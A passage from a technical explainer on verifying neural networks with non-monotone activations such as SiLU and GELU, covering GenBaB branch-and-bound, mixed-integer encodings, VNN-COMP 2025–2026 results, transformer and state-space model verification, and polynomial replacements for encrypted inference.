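- if x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the output is x₁, which is at most 4;
- if x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, the output is x₂, which is at most 3.

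For a lower bound, the verifier also has to use the condition that defines the case. When x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, the input box alone gives x₂ ≥ 1. But the condition implies x₂ ≥ x₂ + β(x₁ − x₂) for any β ≥ 0, and β = 1 gives x₂ ≥ x₁ ≥ 2, which is the true minimum. Here β is a Lagrange multiplier, and the β in the name of the verifier α,β-CROWN refers to such multipliers.

Because a ReLU network has finitely many cases and is affine in each one, the search always ends with the right answer, given enough time.

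SiLU isn't linear on any interval, so a gap between its bounding lines remains after any finite number of splits. Its second derivative never exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, so on an interval of width h the chord stays within h²/16 of the curve, and cutting the interval into ten equal parts makes this limit a hundred times smaller. Fine enough splits can therefore prove that the smallest margin on the input set is positive when it is, but if that margin is exactly zero, the remaining gap always leaves the question undecided.

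### Where to split the test neuron

Splitting [−3, 0] at −1.2785, where SiLU reaches its minimum, gives two monotone pieces. SiLU falls on the left piece, where its range is [−0.2785, −0.1423], and rises on the right piece, where its range is [−0.2785, 0]. Endpoint evaluation is correct on both pieces if the verifier swaps the endpoints on the left one. The exact-range rule already gave the neuron's overall range without a split, but the split lowers the upper bound in the left case from 0 to −0.1423.

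Splitting at the inflection point, −2.3994, gives a concave piece and a convex piece. On each piece, the chord and every tangent are valid bounds, so the verifier doesn't have to search for valid tangent points. Endpoint evaluation still fails on the right piece, where it gives a lower bound of −0.1997, which is above the function's minimum.

The table gives the total area between the lower and upper bounds, added over both pieces.

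| Split point | Exact intervals | Best pair of lines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.835 | 0.607 |
| −2.3994 (inflection point) | 0.703 | 0.427 |
| −1.5 (midpoint) | 0.615 | 0.166 |
| −1.2785 (minimum) | 0.591 | 0.130 |
| −1.08 | 0.557 | 0.118 |
| −0.343 | 0.411 | 0.327 |

The inflection point is a poor place to split, even for linear bounds. SiLU is almost straight to the left of it, so the right piece keeps nearly all the curvature. The best split for linear bounds is near −1.08, and the best for interval bounds is near −0.343, where SiLU has the same value as at −3.

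The minimum is a good split point for lines because it lies near the middle of the curved part. Monotonicity doesn't matter here, since adding 0.1z to SiLU removes the minimum without moving the best split point for lines.

### How GenBaB chooses its splits

GenBaB, the branch-and-bound method of Shi and colleagues, extends α,β-CROWN from ReLU to general nonlinear functions. It works as follows:

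1. It bounds the whole problem with linear bounds and stops if these prove the property.
2. Otherwise it takes an unproved case, scores the neurons and picks one to split.
3. It looks up a split point for that neuron's interval, creates two cases and bounds each, with Lagrange multipliers for the new conditions. To save time, it keeps the old intervals of all the other neurons.
4. It discards the cases it has proved and puts the rest back in the pool.

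The property holds once the pool is empty. In practice, GenBaB processes many cases at once on a graphics processor.

The score estimates how much the final bound would improve if GenBaB split a given neuron. Computing the real bound for every candidate would take too long. But narrowing one neuron's interval changes only the lines of the functions that directly follow it, so GenBaB recomputes those lines and reuses most of its earlier work. This gives a new bound that is linear in the neuron's value. To express that bound in terms of the network's input without going back layer by layer, GenBaB substitutes lower and upper bounds on the neuron that are linear in the input, which it stored during the initial pass. BaBSR, an older heuristic for ReLU networks, stops just before the split neuron and ignores the remaining linear terms, which makes its estimates less precise.

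GenBaB chooses split points before verification. For every interval [l, u] within [−5, 5] whose endpoints lie on a grid with steps of 0.01, it tries many split points and stores in a table the one that leaves the smallest total area between the bounding lines. During verification, it uses the entry for the nearest stored interval, or the midpoint if the table has no valid entry. With the best possible lines, this rule would split the test neuron near −1.08. Building the table took 82 seconds for a GELU network and 112 seconds for a sine network, and GenBaB uses the same table for every image tested on that network.

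Once GenBaB has split a GELU or sine neuron, it bounds each piece with the adjustable tangents described earlier. Products need a different relaxation because they have two inputs. If x lies in [l₁, u₁] and y in [l₂, u₂], then (x − l₁)(y − l₂) ≥ 0 and (u₁ − x)(u₂ − y) ≥ 0. Multiplying these out gives two lower bounds:

xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂  and  xy ≥ u₂x + u₁y − u₁u₂.

Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also valid, and GenBaB adjusts the weight to improve the final bound. The upper bounds work the same way. At the centre of the box, the lower and upper bounds differ by half the product of the two interval widths, so halving one factor's interval only halves the gap. For a smooth function of one variable, halving the interval reduces the gap to about a quarter.

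One value can also feed several functions. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, the same value enters both a tanh and a product. GenBaB therefore splits the value, which tightens the bounds on every function that uses it. It chooses the split point using the sum of the areas between those functions' bounds.

### Results by activation

Shi and colleagues tested networks with four or six layers of 100 to 500 neurons on CIFAR-10 images, with ε = 1/255 and a limit of 300 seconds per image. They removed images that plain CROWN could verify and images on which an attack found a counterexample, then kept 100 per network. The table gives their total results for each activation.

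| Activation (images) | No splitting | BaBSR, midpoint splits | New score, midpoint splits | Full GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (400) | 126 | 138 | 193 | 196 |
| Tanh (200) | 31 | 42 | 58 | 59 |
| Sine (300) | 10 | 24 | 111 | 117 |
| GELU (300) | 104 | 157 | 169 | 186 |

The new score helped most on sine, and the stored split points helped most on GELU. On the widest GELU network, though, full GenBaB verified 39 images, no more than BaBSR with midpoint splits. Without splitting, sine had the lowest success rate and GELU the highest, although neither is monotone, so monotonicity alone doesn't predict which networks are hard. These rates apply only to difficult images, and GenBaB's success rate on all images would be different.

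The gains from splitting varied in the other GELU tests. On a residual network, a convolutional design in which some connections skip layers, splitting raised the number of verified images from 24 to 74. On the smallest fully connected GELU network, it raised the number from 39 to 65 at ε = 2/255, but only from 34 to 35 at ε = 8/255. Shi and colleagues did not test SiLU.

Few other verifiers could serve as baselines for the non-monotone networks. PRIMA, which bounds several neurons jointly, doesn't support sine or GELU. On three fully connected MNIST networks with sigmoid, GenBaB verified 71, 83 and 62 of 100 images, compared with 65, 81 and 56 for VeriNet. An earlier paper reported that a method based on Marabou verified 96 images on the third network, but that can't be right, because eight of the 100 images have counterexamples and so at most 92 can be verified.

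GenBaB also verified a model that plans the output of power plants. The specification limits how far a plan may violate the grid's physical constraints, and computing the violations involves sines, squares and products. Of 23 instances, one has a counterexample, and GenBaB proved the other 22. It proved 16 without splitting and 21 when it split only the ReLU neurons, using the new score, so splitting other functions as well added one instance on this problem.

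### Exact encodings for piecewise-linear functions

For the search, a verifier can also use a solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Li and colleagues give an exact encoding for any continuous piecewise-linear activation, monotone or not. The encoding represents each point on the graph as a weighted average of the breakpoints at the two ends of its piece.

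Take the earlier example f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| on [0, 2], which has breakpoints at 0, 1 and 2. With non-negative weights λ₀, λ₁ and λ₂ that add up to 1, the encoding sets

x = λ₁ + 2λ₂  and  f(x) = λ₁.

These equations alone allow points that are not on the graph of f. For example, the weights λ₀ = λ₂ = ½ give x = 1 and an output of 0, but f(1) = 1. A binary variable g with the constraints λ₂ ≤ g and λ₀ ≤ 1 − g rules out such points. Setting g = 0 leaves only the rising piece, and setting g = 1 leaves only the falling piece.

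A function with κ pieces needs log₂ κ binary variables, rounded up, so 32 pieces take five variables instead of 32. Each piece gets a binary code, and the codes of neighbouring pieces differ in one digit so that both pieces can use the breakpoint between them. For ReLU, this takes one binary variable per neuron, the same as the usual encoding. Li and colleagues report 96 binary variables instead of 192 on an MNIST network with 96 hidden ReLU neurons, but they compare with an encoding that has one variable per piece.

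If the solver finds the true optimum, the answer is sound and complete for piecewise-linear networks. To find it faster, Li and colleagues use one program to propose a piece for every neuron and a linear program to check whether any input produces that combination. Once the pieces in earlier layers are fixed, each choice for a ReLU neuron in the next layer confines the input to one side of a plane. If no input satisfies all the choices in that layer, then by Helly's theorem on overlapping convex sets, some n₀ + 1 or fewer of them already conflict, where n₀ is the number of input variables. The solver can exclude every combination that contains the same conflict.

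On a network that detects forged banknotes, with four inputs and 24 hidden ReLU neurons, this reduced the average time per sample at ε = 0.12 from 20.6 to 1.4 seconds. The theorem is much less useful for images. With 784 pixels, it allows conflicts of up to 785 choices, and many layers have fewer neurons than that.

### Step envelopes and a guaranteed decision

SiLU and GELU aren't piecewise linear, so this encoding can't represent them exactly. Li and colleagues instead split each activation into its two increasing parts, then use the step functions described earlier. The solver searches over individual inputs x, and for each x the constraints give a lower and an upper bound on every neuron. The steps are the only source of error because the calculation starts from a single point rather than a box.

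Let Δ be the width of the widest cell and Mₗ the largest absolute slope of the activation in layer l. The steps in that layer add an error of at most MₗΔ. Each later layer r can multiply the error by at most Mᵣ‖Wᵣ‖, where ‖Wᵣ‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights going into any one neuron. Adding up the layers, and doubling because a margin involves two outputs, gives

C = 2 Σₗ Mₗ · Π(r > l) Mᵣ‖Wᵣ‖.

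Li and colleagues prove that the computed lower and upper bounds on the smallest margin m* are both within CΔ of m*. The error limit is therefore proportional to the cell width, so halving the cells halves it. If m* isn't zero, the method is certain to reach a decision once

Δ < |m*| / (2C).

Their error bound would allow cells twice as wide, because both bounds have the same sign as m* whenever CΔ < |m*|.

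The guarantee can require very fine cells. With three layers, each with slopes of at most 1 and ‖W‖ = 10, C is 2 × (1 + 10 + 100) = 222. For a margin of 1, the cells must be narrower than 1/444, so a pre-activation range of width 5 needs more than 2,200 cells. The logarithmic encoding uses 12 binary variables for each of the neuron's two bounds, but the number of continuous variables still grows with the number of cells.

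For non-monotone activations the formula gives a larger C, because the rewritten weight matrix [W, −W] has twice the absolute row sums of W. For SiLU, this C is larger than necessary. SiLU's two increasing parts have slopes of at most about 1.1 and 0.1, so together they magnify an error by a factor of at most 1.2 before the next layer's weights apply, while the formula uses 2.2.

The main experiments with smooth activations all use sigmoid, so the only evidence for GELU and SiLU is the proof. On an MNIST network with 96 hidden sigmoid neurons, Li and colleagues increased the number of cells per neuron from 2 to 64 and tested 100 images at nine perturbation sizes. The share of images with a definite answer rose towards 100% at every perturbation size. The largest logarithmic model they list for this experiment has 31,842 non-zero coefficients, but the network's first layer alone has 50,176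 weights. The listed model sizes must therefore describe a smaller network or only part of this one.

They also ran small sigmoid networks for classifying iris flowers on an Ising machine. With five cells per neuron, the machine counted as many vulnerable samples as an exact solver at every perturbation size but one, where it found 52 instead of 53. The machine was slower at this scale, taking 1.8 to 12 milliseconds compared with 0.3 to 1.2 for the conventional solver.

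### Non-monotone functions in the verification competitions

The annual competition VNN-COMP runs verifiers on shared benchmarks and equally priced hardware. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, which includes GenBaB, came first, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

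The 2026 edition had 24 benchmarks in its regular track and six in its extended track. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe three that clearly involve non-monotone functions:

- ml4acopf, the power-plant problem described above, now with 69 instances that involve sines, cosines and squares;
- ViT, with 200 instances on small vision transformers, which contain products and softmax;
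- a Collins Aerospace benchmark with six instances, whose network squares some of its values.

Some networks in two other benchmarks also contain vision transformers. None of the descriptions mentions GELU or SiLU, but the organisers had not yet received descriptions of four new benchmarks in the extended track.

| Tool | Regular track (maximum 2,400) | Extended track (maximum 600) | Entered ml4acopf |
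|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 600.0 | yes |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 574.0 | yes |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 478.0 | yes |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | did not enter | yes |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 271.3 | yes |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 158.0 | no |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | did not enter | no |

α,β-CROWN's 600 points mean that it had the best score, or tied for it, on all six extended benchmarks, including the one with squares. In the regular track it lost only 56 points in total, so it must have scored at least 44 out of 100 on ml4acopf and on ViT. These scores are relative to the best tool and don't show how many instances remained unsolved. Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code.

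The overall ranking is a poor measure of how well verifiers handle non-monotone activations, because most of the benchmarks use only ReLU. Bright, which supports only ReLU, came seventh of 13 in the regular track.

The competition is also unlikely to expose a verifier that bounds non-monotone functions incorrectly. The ViT benchmark leaves out most images with known counterexamples, so it may fail to reveal unsound tools, as its proposers warn. A verifier that wrongly claims a proof loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Two other benchmarks, SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU, test soundness with counterexamples or answers that their designers know in advance, but their networks use only ReLU, so a tool could pass both and still bound SiLU incorrectly by evaluating it only at the endpoints of its input interval.

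## Transformers: bounding the non-monotone parts or replacing them

Transformers contain non-monotone operations in every layer, so a verifier can't handle them only at the output. The verifier can bound these operations as they are, or the model's designer can replace them with functions that are easier to verify, which changes the model.

A transformer represents its input as a list of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, with a vector for each. Each layer has a feedforward block, which processes every token separately, and an attention block, which mixes information between tokens.

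In BERT and GPT-2, the feedforward block has one hidden layer with GELU. Many later models use gated units, which apply an activation function to one weighted sum of the inputs and multiply the result by another. If x and y are the two sums, a SwiGLU unit outputs SiLU(x) · y and a GeGLU unit outputs GELU(x) · y. Qwen3 uses SwiGLU and Gemma uses GeGLU, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026).

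The attention block computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token, all linear in the block's input. It scores every pair of tokens by the dot product of one token's query and the other's key. Softmax turns each token's scores into weights, and the block outputs the weighted average of the values. Attention therefore multiplies uncertain numbers by each other twice, once before softmax and once after.

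### Why the shape of SiLU isn't enough

The derivative of SiLU(x) · y with respect to x is SiLU′(x) · y. If y is positive, the output falls and then rises as x grows, like SiLU, and if y is negative, it rises and then falls.

Even where SiLU is increasing, SiLU(x) · y falls as x increases if y is negative. For example, let x lie in [0, 2] and y in [−1, 1]. The lower ends of both intervals give SiLU(0) × (−1) = 0, but x = 2 and y = −1 give −1.76, so the lower ends don't give a valid lower bound. Replacing SiLU with ReLU wouldn't restore monotonicity, because ReLU(x) · y also falls as x increases above 0 when y is negative.

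Interval arithmetic bounds the gated unit SiLU(x)·y by finding the exact range of SiLU(x), multiplying each end of that range by each end of the interval for y, and taking the smallest and largest products. For the test neuron, with x in [−3, 0], SiLU's range is [−0.2785, 0]. If y lies in [−1, 2], the products are 0.2785, −0.557, 0 and 0, so the gated unit lies in [−0.557, 0.2785]. Evaluating SiLU only at the endpoints of x would give [−0.285, 0.142], which is about half as wide as it should be.

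The correct interval is exact if x and y vary independently, but in a real unit they depend on the same inputs. If y = x + 2, for example, the output's true range is about [−0.302, 0.142], and the interval is nearly twice as wide. Splitting at x = −2, where y changes sign, lowers the upper bound only to 0.238 and leaves the lower bound at −0.557.

A further difficulty with slope bounds is that a verifier needs an interval for y before it can compute them. SiLU's slope always lies between about −0.1 and 1.1, but the gated unit multiplies it by y, which has no fixed limit. *Hista and Numca* (2026) notes that SwiGLU's slopes are unbounded over the whole space but bounded on any closed, bounded region. In the example, the slope in x lies in [−0.5, 1], and Meyer's two-corner rule gives [−1.78, 1.50], almost four times as wide as the four-product interval.

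### Softmax between layers

A verifier can often drop the softmax at a classifier's output because softmax preserves the order of the logits. In attention, the softmax outputs multiply the value vectors, so the result depends on the size of those outputs and the verifier has to keep the softmax.

To bound a margin, the verifier needs the smallest value of a weighted average,

F(s) = Σ cⱼ exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sⱼ),

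where sⱼ is the score of token j and cⱼ measures how much that token's value raises the margin. Increasing sⱼ pulls the average towards cⱼ. F therefore rises with sⱼ if cⱼ is above the average of the other tokens, and falls if it is below. That average depends on the other scores, so the direction can change from one part of the input set to another.

But the direction can't change while only sⱼ moves, so the minimum occurs with every score at one end of its interval. With K tokens, this leaves 2ᴷ combinations. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that checking K + 1 of them is enough. The method sorts the tokens by cⱼ and, for each m from 0 to K, tries giving the m tokens with the smallest coefficients their highest scores and the rest their lowest.

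With coefficients 0, 1 and 3 and every score in [−1, 1], the four candidates are 1.333, 0.426, 0.658 and 1.333, so the minimum is 0.426. Bounding each softmax weight separately gives a lower bound of only 0.254, because it sets the second and third weights both to their lowest values without requiring the weights to add up to 1.

On small attention models that distinguish the digits 0 and 1, with pixel changes of up to 0.03, CROWN alone certified 20.3% of correctly classified images with 16 tokens and 46.5% with 49. Adding this calculation raised these shares to 77.8% and 92.5%. With all ten digits and 16 tokens, the share was only 1.2%. For complete blocks with attention and a feedforward part, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi certified 14.0% of Fashion-MNIST images at 0.02, versus 5.6% for CROWN alone.

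The method's minimum is the best that can be computed from a separate interval for each score. The remaining looseness comes from those intervals and from the other layers, and it grows with the number of tokens. On synthetic attention problems, the method certified 18.0% of cases with four tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more.

### Bounding a whole transformer

The dot products in attention are sums of products qk, where q and k are entries of a query and a key. Two planes bound each product from above. If q and k both lie in [0, 1], the planes are simply q and k. The smaller of the two is a tighter bound, but it isn't linear. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write it with a ReLU:

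min(q, k) = q − ReLU(q − k).

Since ReLU(t) is at least αt for any α between 0 and 1, this gives the linear bound

qk ≤ (1 − α)q + αk.

The result is a weighted average of the two planes, the same kind of bound that GenBaB uses for products. The paper compares its new method, BuFFeT, with CrownBaF, a transformer verifier from 2020 that always uses α = 0. One version of BuFFeT chooses α = 0 or 1 by a rule, and another adjusts every α by gradient descent to raise the final margin.

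The rule compares how far the ReLU's input can go above and below zero. In the printed formulas, these distances are always equal because each is the product of the widths of the intervals for q and k. In the example, q − k ranges over [−1, 1]. The printed rule therefore never prefers one plane, so any gains from this version must come from how the code breaks ties or from a different calculation of the range.

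Liu and colleagues tested ten classifiers of film and business reviews. Eight were transformers with one, two, three or six layers of width 512, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model. In each of 1,400 tasks, they perturbed one word's vector and looked for the largest perturbation that the verifier could prove harmless. With one layer, all methods gave similar results. With six layers, the rule-based version certified perturbations up to 1.8 times as large as CrownBaF's, and the optimised version up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT, the gain reached about 2.7 times.

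The optimised version is slow. On film reviews with the six-layer model, it took an average of 974 seconds per task, compared with 11 for CrownBaF and 13 for the rule-based version.

All ten models use ReLU in their feedforward blocks, including TinyBERT, although BERT uses GELU. The standard transformers also don't divide by the standard deviation, as is usual, when they normalise their vectors. The proofs apply to the trained networks tested, but those networks already avoided two of the functions that make ordinary transformers hard to verify. The method could use the GELU lines described earlier, but these experiments don't show how much precision it would lose with them.

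The six-layer models seem to be among the largest transformers verified from input to output; GenBaB's vision transformers are also small. Their six layers have about 9.4 million weights, not counting the word vectors. Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, has about 700 times as many. The property is also narrow, since only one word varies, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region around that word's vector may contain few real words.

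### Keeping SiLU in a recurrent model

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, keep SiLU in their bounds, but for Mamba and similar state-space models. These read a text one token at a time and store what they need in a state of fixed size, without attention. Each entry of the state follows

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where the network computes aₜ and uₜ from recent tokens, and aₜ is at least 0 and below 1.

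Computing aₜ and uₜ involves SiLU, so that step needs exact ranges. But the update is monotone in the state, because a larger old state never produces a smaller new one. Given the intervals for aₜ and uₜ, repeated interval updates therefore add no looseness. If a is 0.9 and u always lies in [−0.1, 0.1], a state that starts at 0 stays in [−1, 1], so a single certificate can cover contexts of any length.

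On one task, Xie and Alanwar trained small minGRU models, a related type, to keep such certificates at over 80% accuracy. With the same training term, Mamba's accuracy fell below 78% on two of three runs. Ordinary training left the interval bounds loose, and the looseness came from computing a and u.

### Replacing GPT-2's activation function

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Neel Somani changes the model to suit the solver. Somani trained versions of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 144 attention heads, with LeakyReLU instead of GELU and sparsemax instead of softmax. Both replacements are piecewise linear. Sparsemax outputs the non-negative weights that add up to 1 and are closest to the scores. With two tokens, a score lead of 0.5 gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and a lead of 1 or more gives 1 and 0. Somani also removed LayerNorm, GPT-2's normalisation, over a further 5,000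 training steps by replacing each standard deviation with a fixed number.

| Model | OpenWebText loss | WikiText-103 perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GELU, softmax, LayerNorm | 3.1340 | 53.0 |
| GELU, sparsemax, LayerNorm | 3.1973 | 55.7 |
| LeakyReLU, sparsemax, LayerNorm | 3.1969 | 57.2 |
| LeakyReLU, sparsemax, no LayerNorm | 3.2056 | 52.5 |

Lower is better in both columns. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. Adding LeakyReLU had almost no effect on the OpenWebText loss, but it raised WikiText-103 perplexity by 2.6%. All the changes together raised OpenWebText perplexity by about 7%, from 23.0 to 24.7. The extra training may explain the last model's good result on WikiText-103.

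These replacements don't make the whole model verifiable, because attention still multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. Somani therefore focused on one task, choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark, and replaced two attention heads with fixed rules based on the tokens and their positions, leaving only those heads' value and output matrices trainable. The final circuit runs from the word vectors through the first feedforward block and one of these heads to the output.

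The verifier proved that this circuit makes the intended choice on all 1,280 listed prompts. It also proved that the choice stays the same when each entry of the final hidden vector changes by up to 0.01. Together, the checks took 67 seconds.

This proof doesn't use monotonicity. For a fixed prompt, every pre-activation is a single known number, so LeakyReLU only multiplies it by 1 or by a fixed slope, and the verifier can do the whole calculation in exact fractions. The perturbation enters after the last activation function, so no interval passes through LeakyReLU. GELU's values aren't exact fractions, but a verifier could enclose each one in a very narrow interval and would probably reach the same conclusions.

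The proof also has little bearing on GPT-2 as people use it, because it covers a circuit in a modified model, on listed prompts, with only two possible answers. Even without the two heads, the model gave the correct answer on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it has other ways to do the task. For a similar task with brackets, the only exact circuit that Somani found used all 144 heads, and there is no proof for it. The solver did verify circuits with their learned attention intact, but only in a model with about 8,000 parameters.

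### Bounding the difference between two networks

A proof about a modified network would carry over to the original if the two networks' outputs were guaranteed to be close enough. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) computes such a guarantee for networks that run on encrypted data. The encryption scheme, CKKS, lets a server process data that it can't read, but only by adding, multiplying and rotating lists of numbers, so GELU has to be replaced with a polynomial.

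A polynomial can follow GELU closely on a chosen interval, but it grows quickly outside that interval. Designers usually choose the interval from sample data. On one CIFAR-10 network designed this way, Kern and colleagues found small rotations and pixel changes that pushed a polynomial's input outside its interval for 46.7% of test images, which can corrupt the network's output. Instead of relying on sample data, they use α-CROWN to compute intervals that hold for every allowed input, and fit a separate polynomial to each neuron.

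To bound the difference between the networks, let z be a neuron's pre-activation in the polynomial network and z − Δ its pre-activation in the original. If p is the polynomial, the post-activations differ by

p(z) − GELU(z − Δ) = [p(z) − GELU(z)] + [GELU(z) − GELU(z − Δ)].

The first bracket is at most the fitting error ε in absolute value. By the mean value theorem, the second equals Δ times GELU's slope at some point between z − Δ and z. The verifier therefore needs the range of that slope.

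GELU's slope is Φ(z) + zφ(z), where φ is the standard normal density. The slope switches between increasing and decreasing only at GELU's inflection points, ±√2, so its smallest and largest values on an interval are at the endpoints or at any inflection points inside the interval. On [−3, 0], the slope is −0.012 at the left end, −0.129 at −√2 and 0.5 at the right end, so its range is [−0.129, 0.5], whereas checking only the endpoints would give [−0.012, 0.5].

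Suppose Δ lies in [−0.01, 0.02] and ε is 0.0001. The second bracket then lies in [−0.005, 0.01], and the difference between the post-activations lies in [−0.0051, 0.0101].

Kern and colleagues use two parallel lines in Δ instead of an interval, so that differences from separate neurons can cancel. If the slope's range has midpoint m and half-width w, valid lines are

mΔ ± (w · max|Δ| + ε).

Here m is 0.186 and w · max|Δ| is 0.0063. Theorem 4.2 as printed has a sign error that makes this term too small when the interval for Δ contains 0 but isn't centred on it. In the example, the theorem gives 0.0052 instead. Its lower line at Δ = 0.02 is then about −0.0016, but GELU falls by 0.0026 between −1.424 and −1.404, so the line is not a valid lower bound there. The error is easy to correct, but the published bounds are reliable only if the code uses the right formula.

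The table gives the largest possible difference in any output, according to those bounds.

| Network | Polynomial degree | ReLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four layers of 256 | 119 | 2.93 | 0.0003 |
| MNIST, six layers of 256 | 119 | 9.34 | 0.046 |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional | 247 | 111 | 18.6 |

GELU does better because it is smooth, so the error of a polynomial approximation falls quickly as the polynomial's degree increases. ReLU is monotone, but its corner at 0 is hard to approximate with a polynomial.

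If each output can change by at most δ, the polynomial network predicts the same class wherever the original's margin is above 2δ. For the four-layer GELU network this threshold is about 0.0006, so almost any robustness proof for the original also covers the polynomial version. For the CIFAR-10 network the threshold is 37. The outputs on the dataset range from −14.7 to 20.3, so no margin can exceed 35, and the bound can't guarantee the class of any of those images. The bound is probably very loose, since the replacement reduced accuracy only from 77.3% to 75.1%.

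These networks have between 64 and 10,300 neurons, and none is a transformer. Kern and colleagues expect looser bounds on deeper networks. The method also relies on the two networks having the same weights. Somani trained the GELU and LeakyReLU versions of GPT-2 separately, so a bound on their difference would have to account for different weights in every layer and would probably be too loose to use. Keeping the weights and changing only the activation function would create large errors from the start, because replacing GELU with ReLU changes a single neuron's output by up to 0.17.
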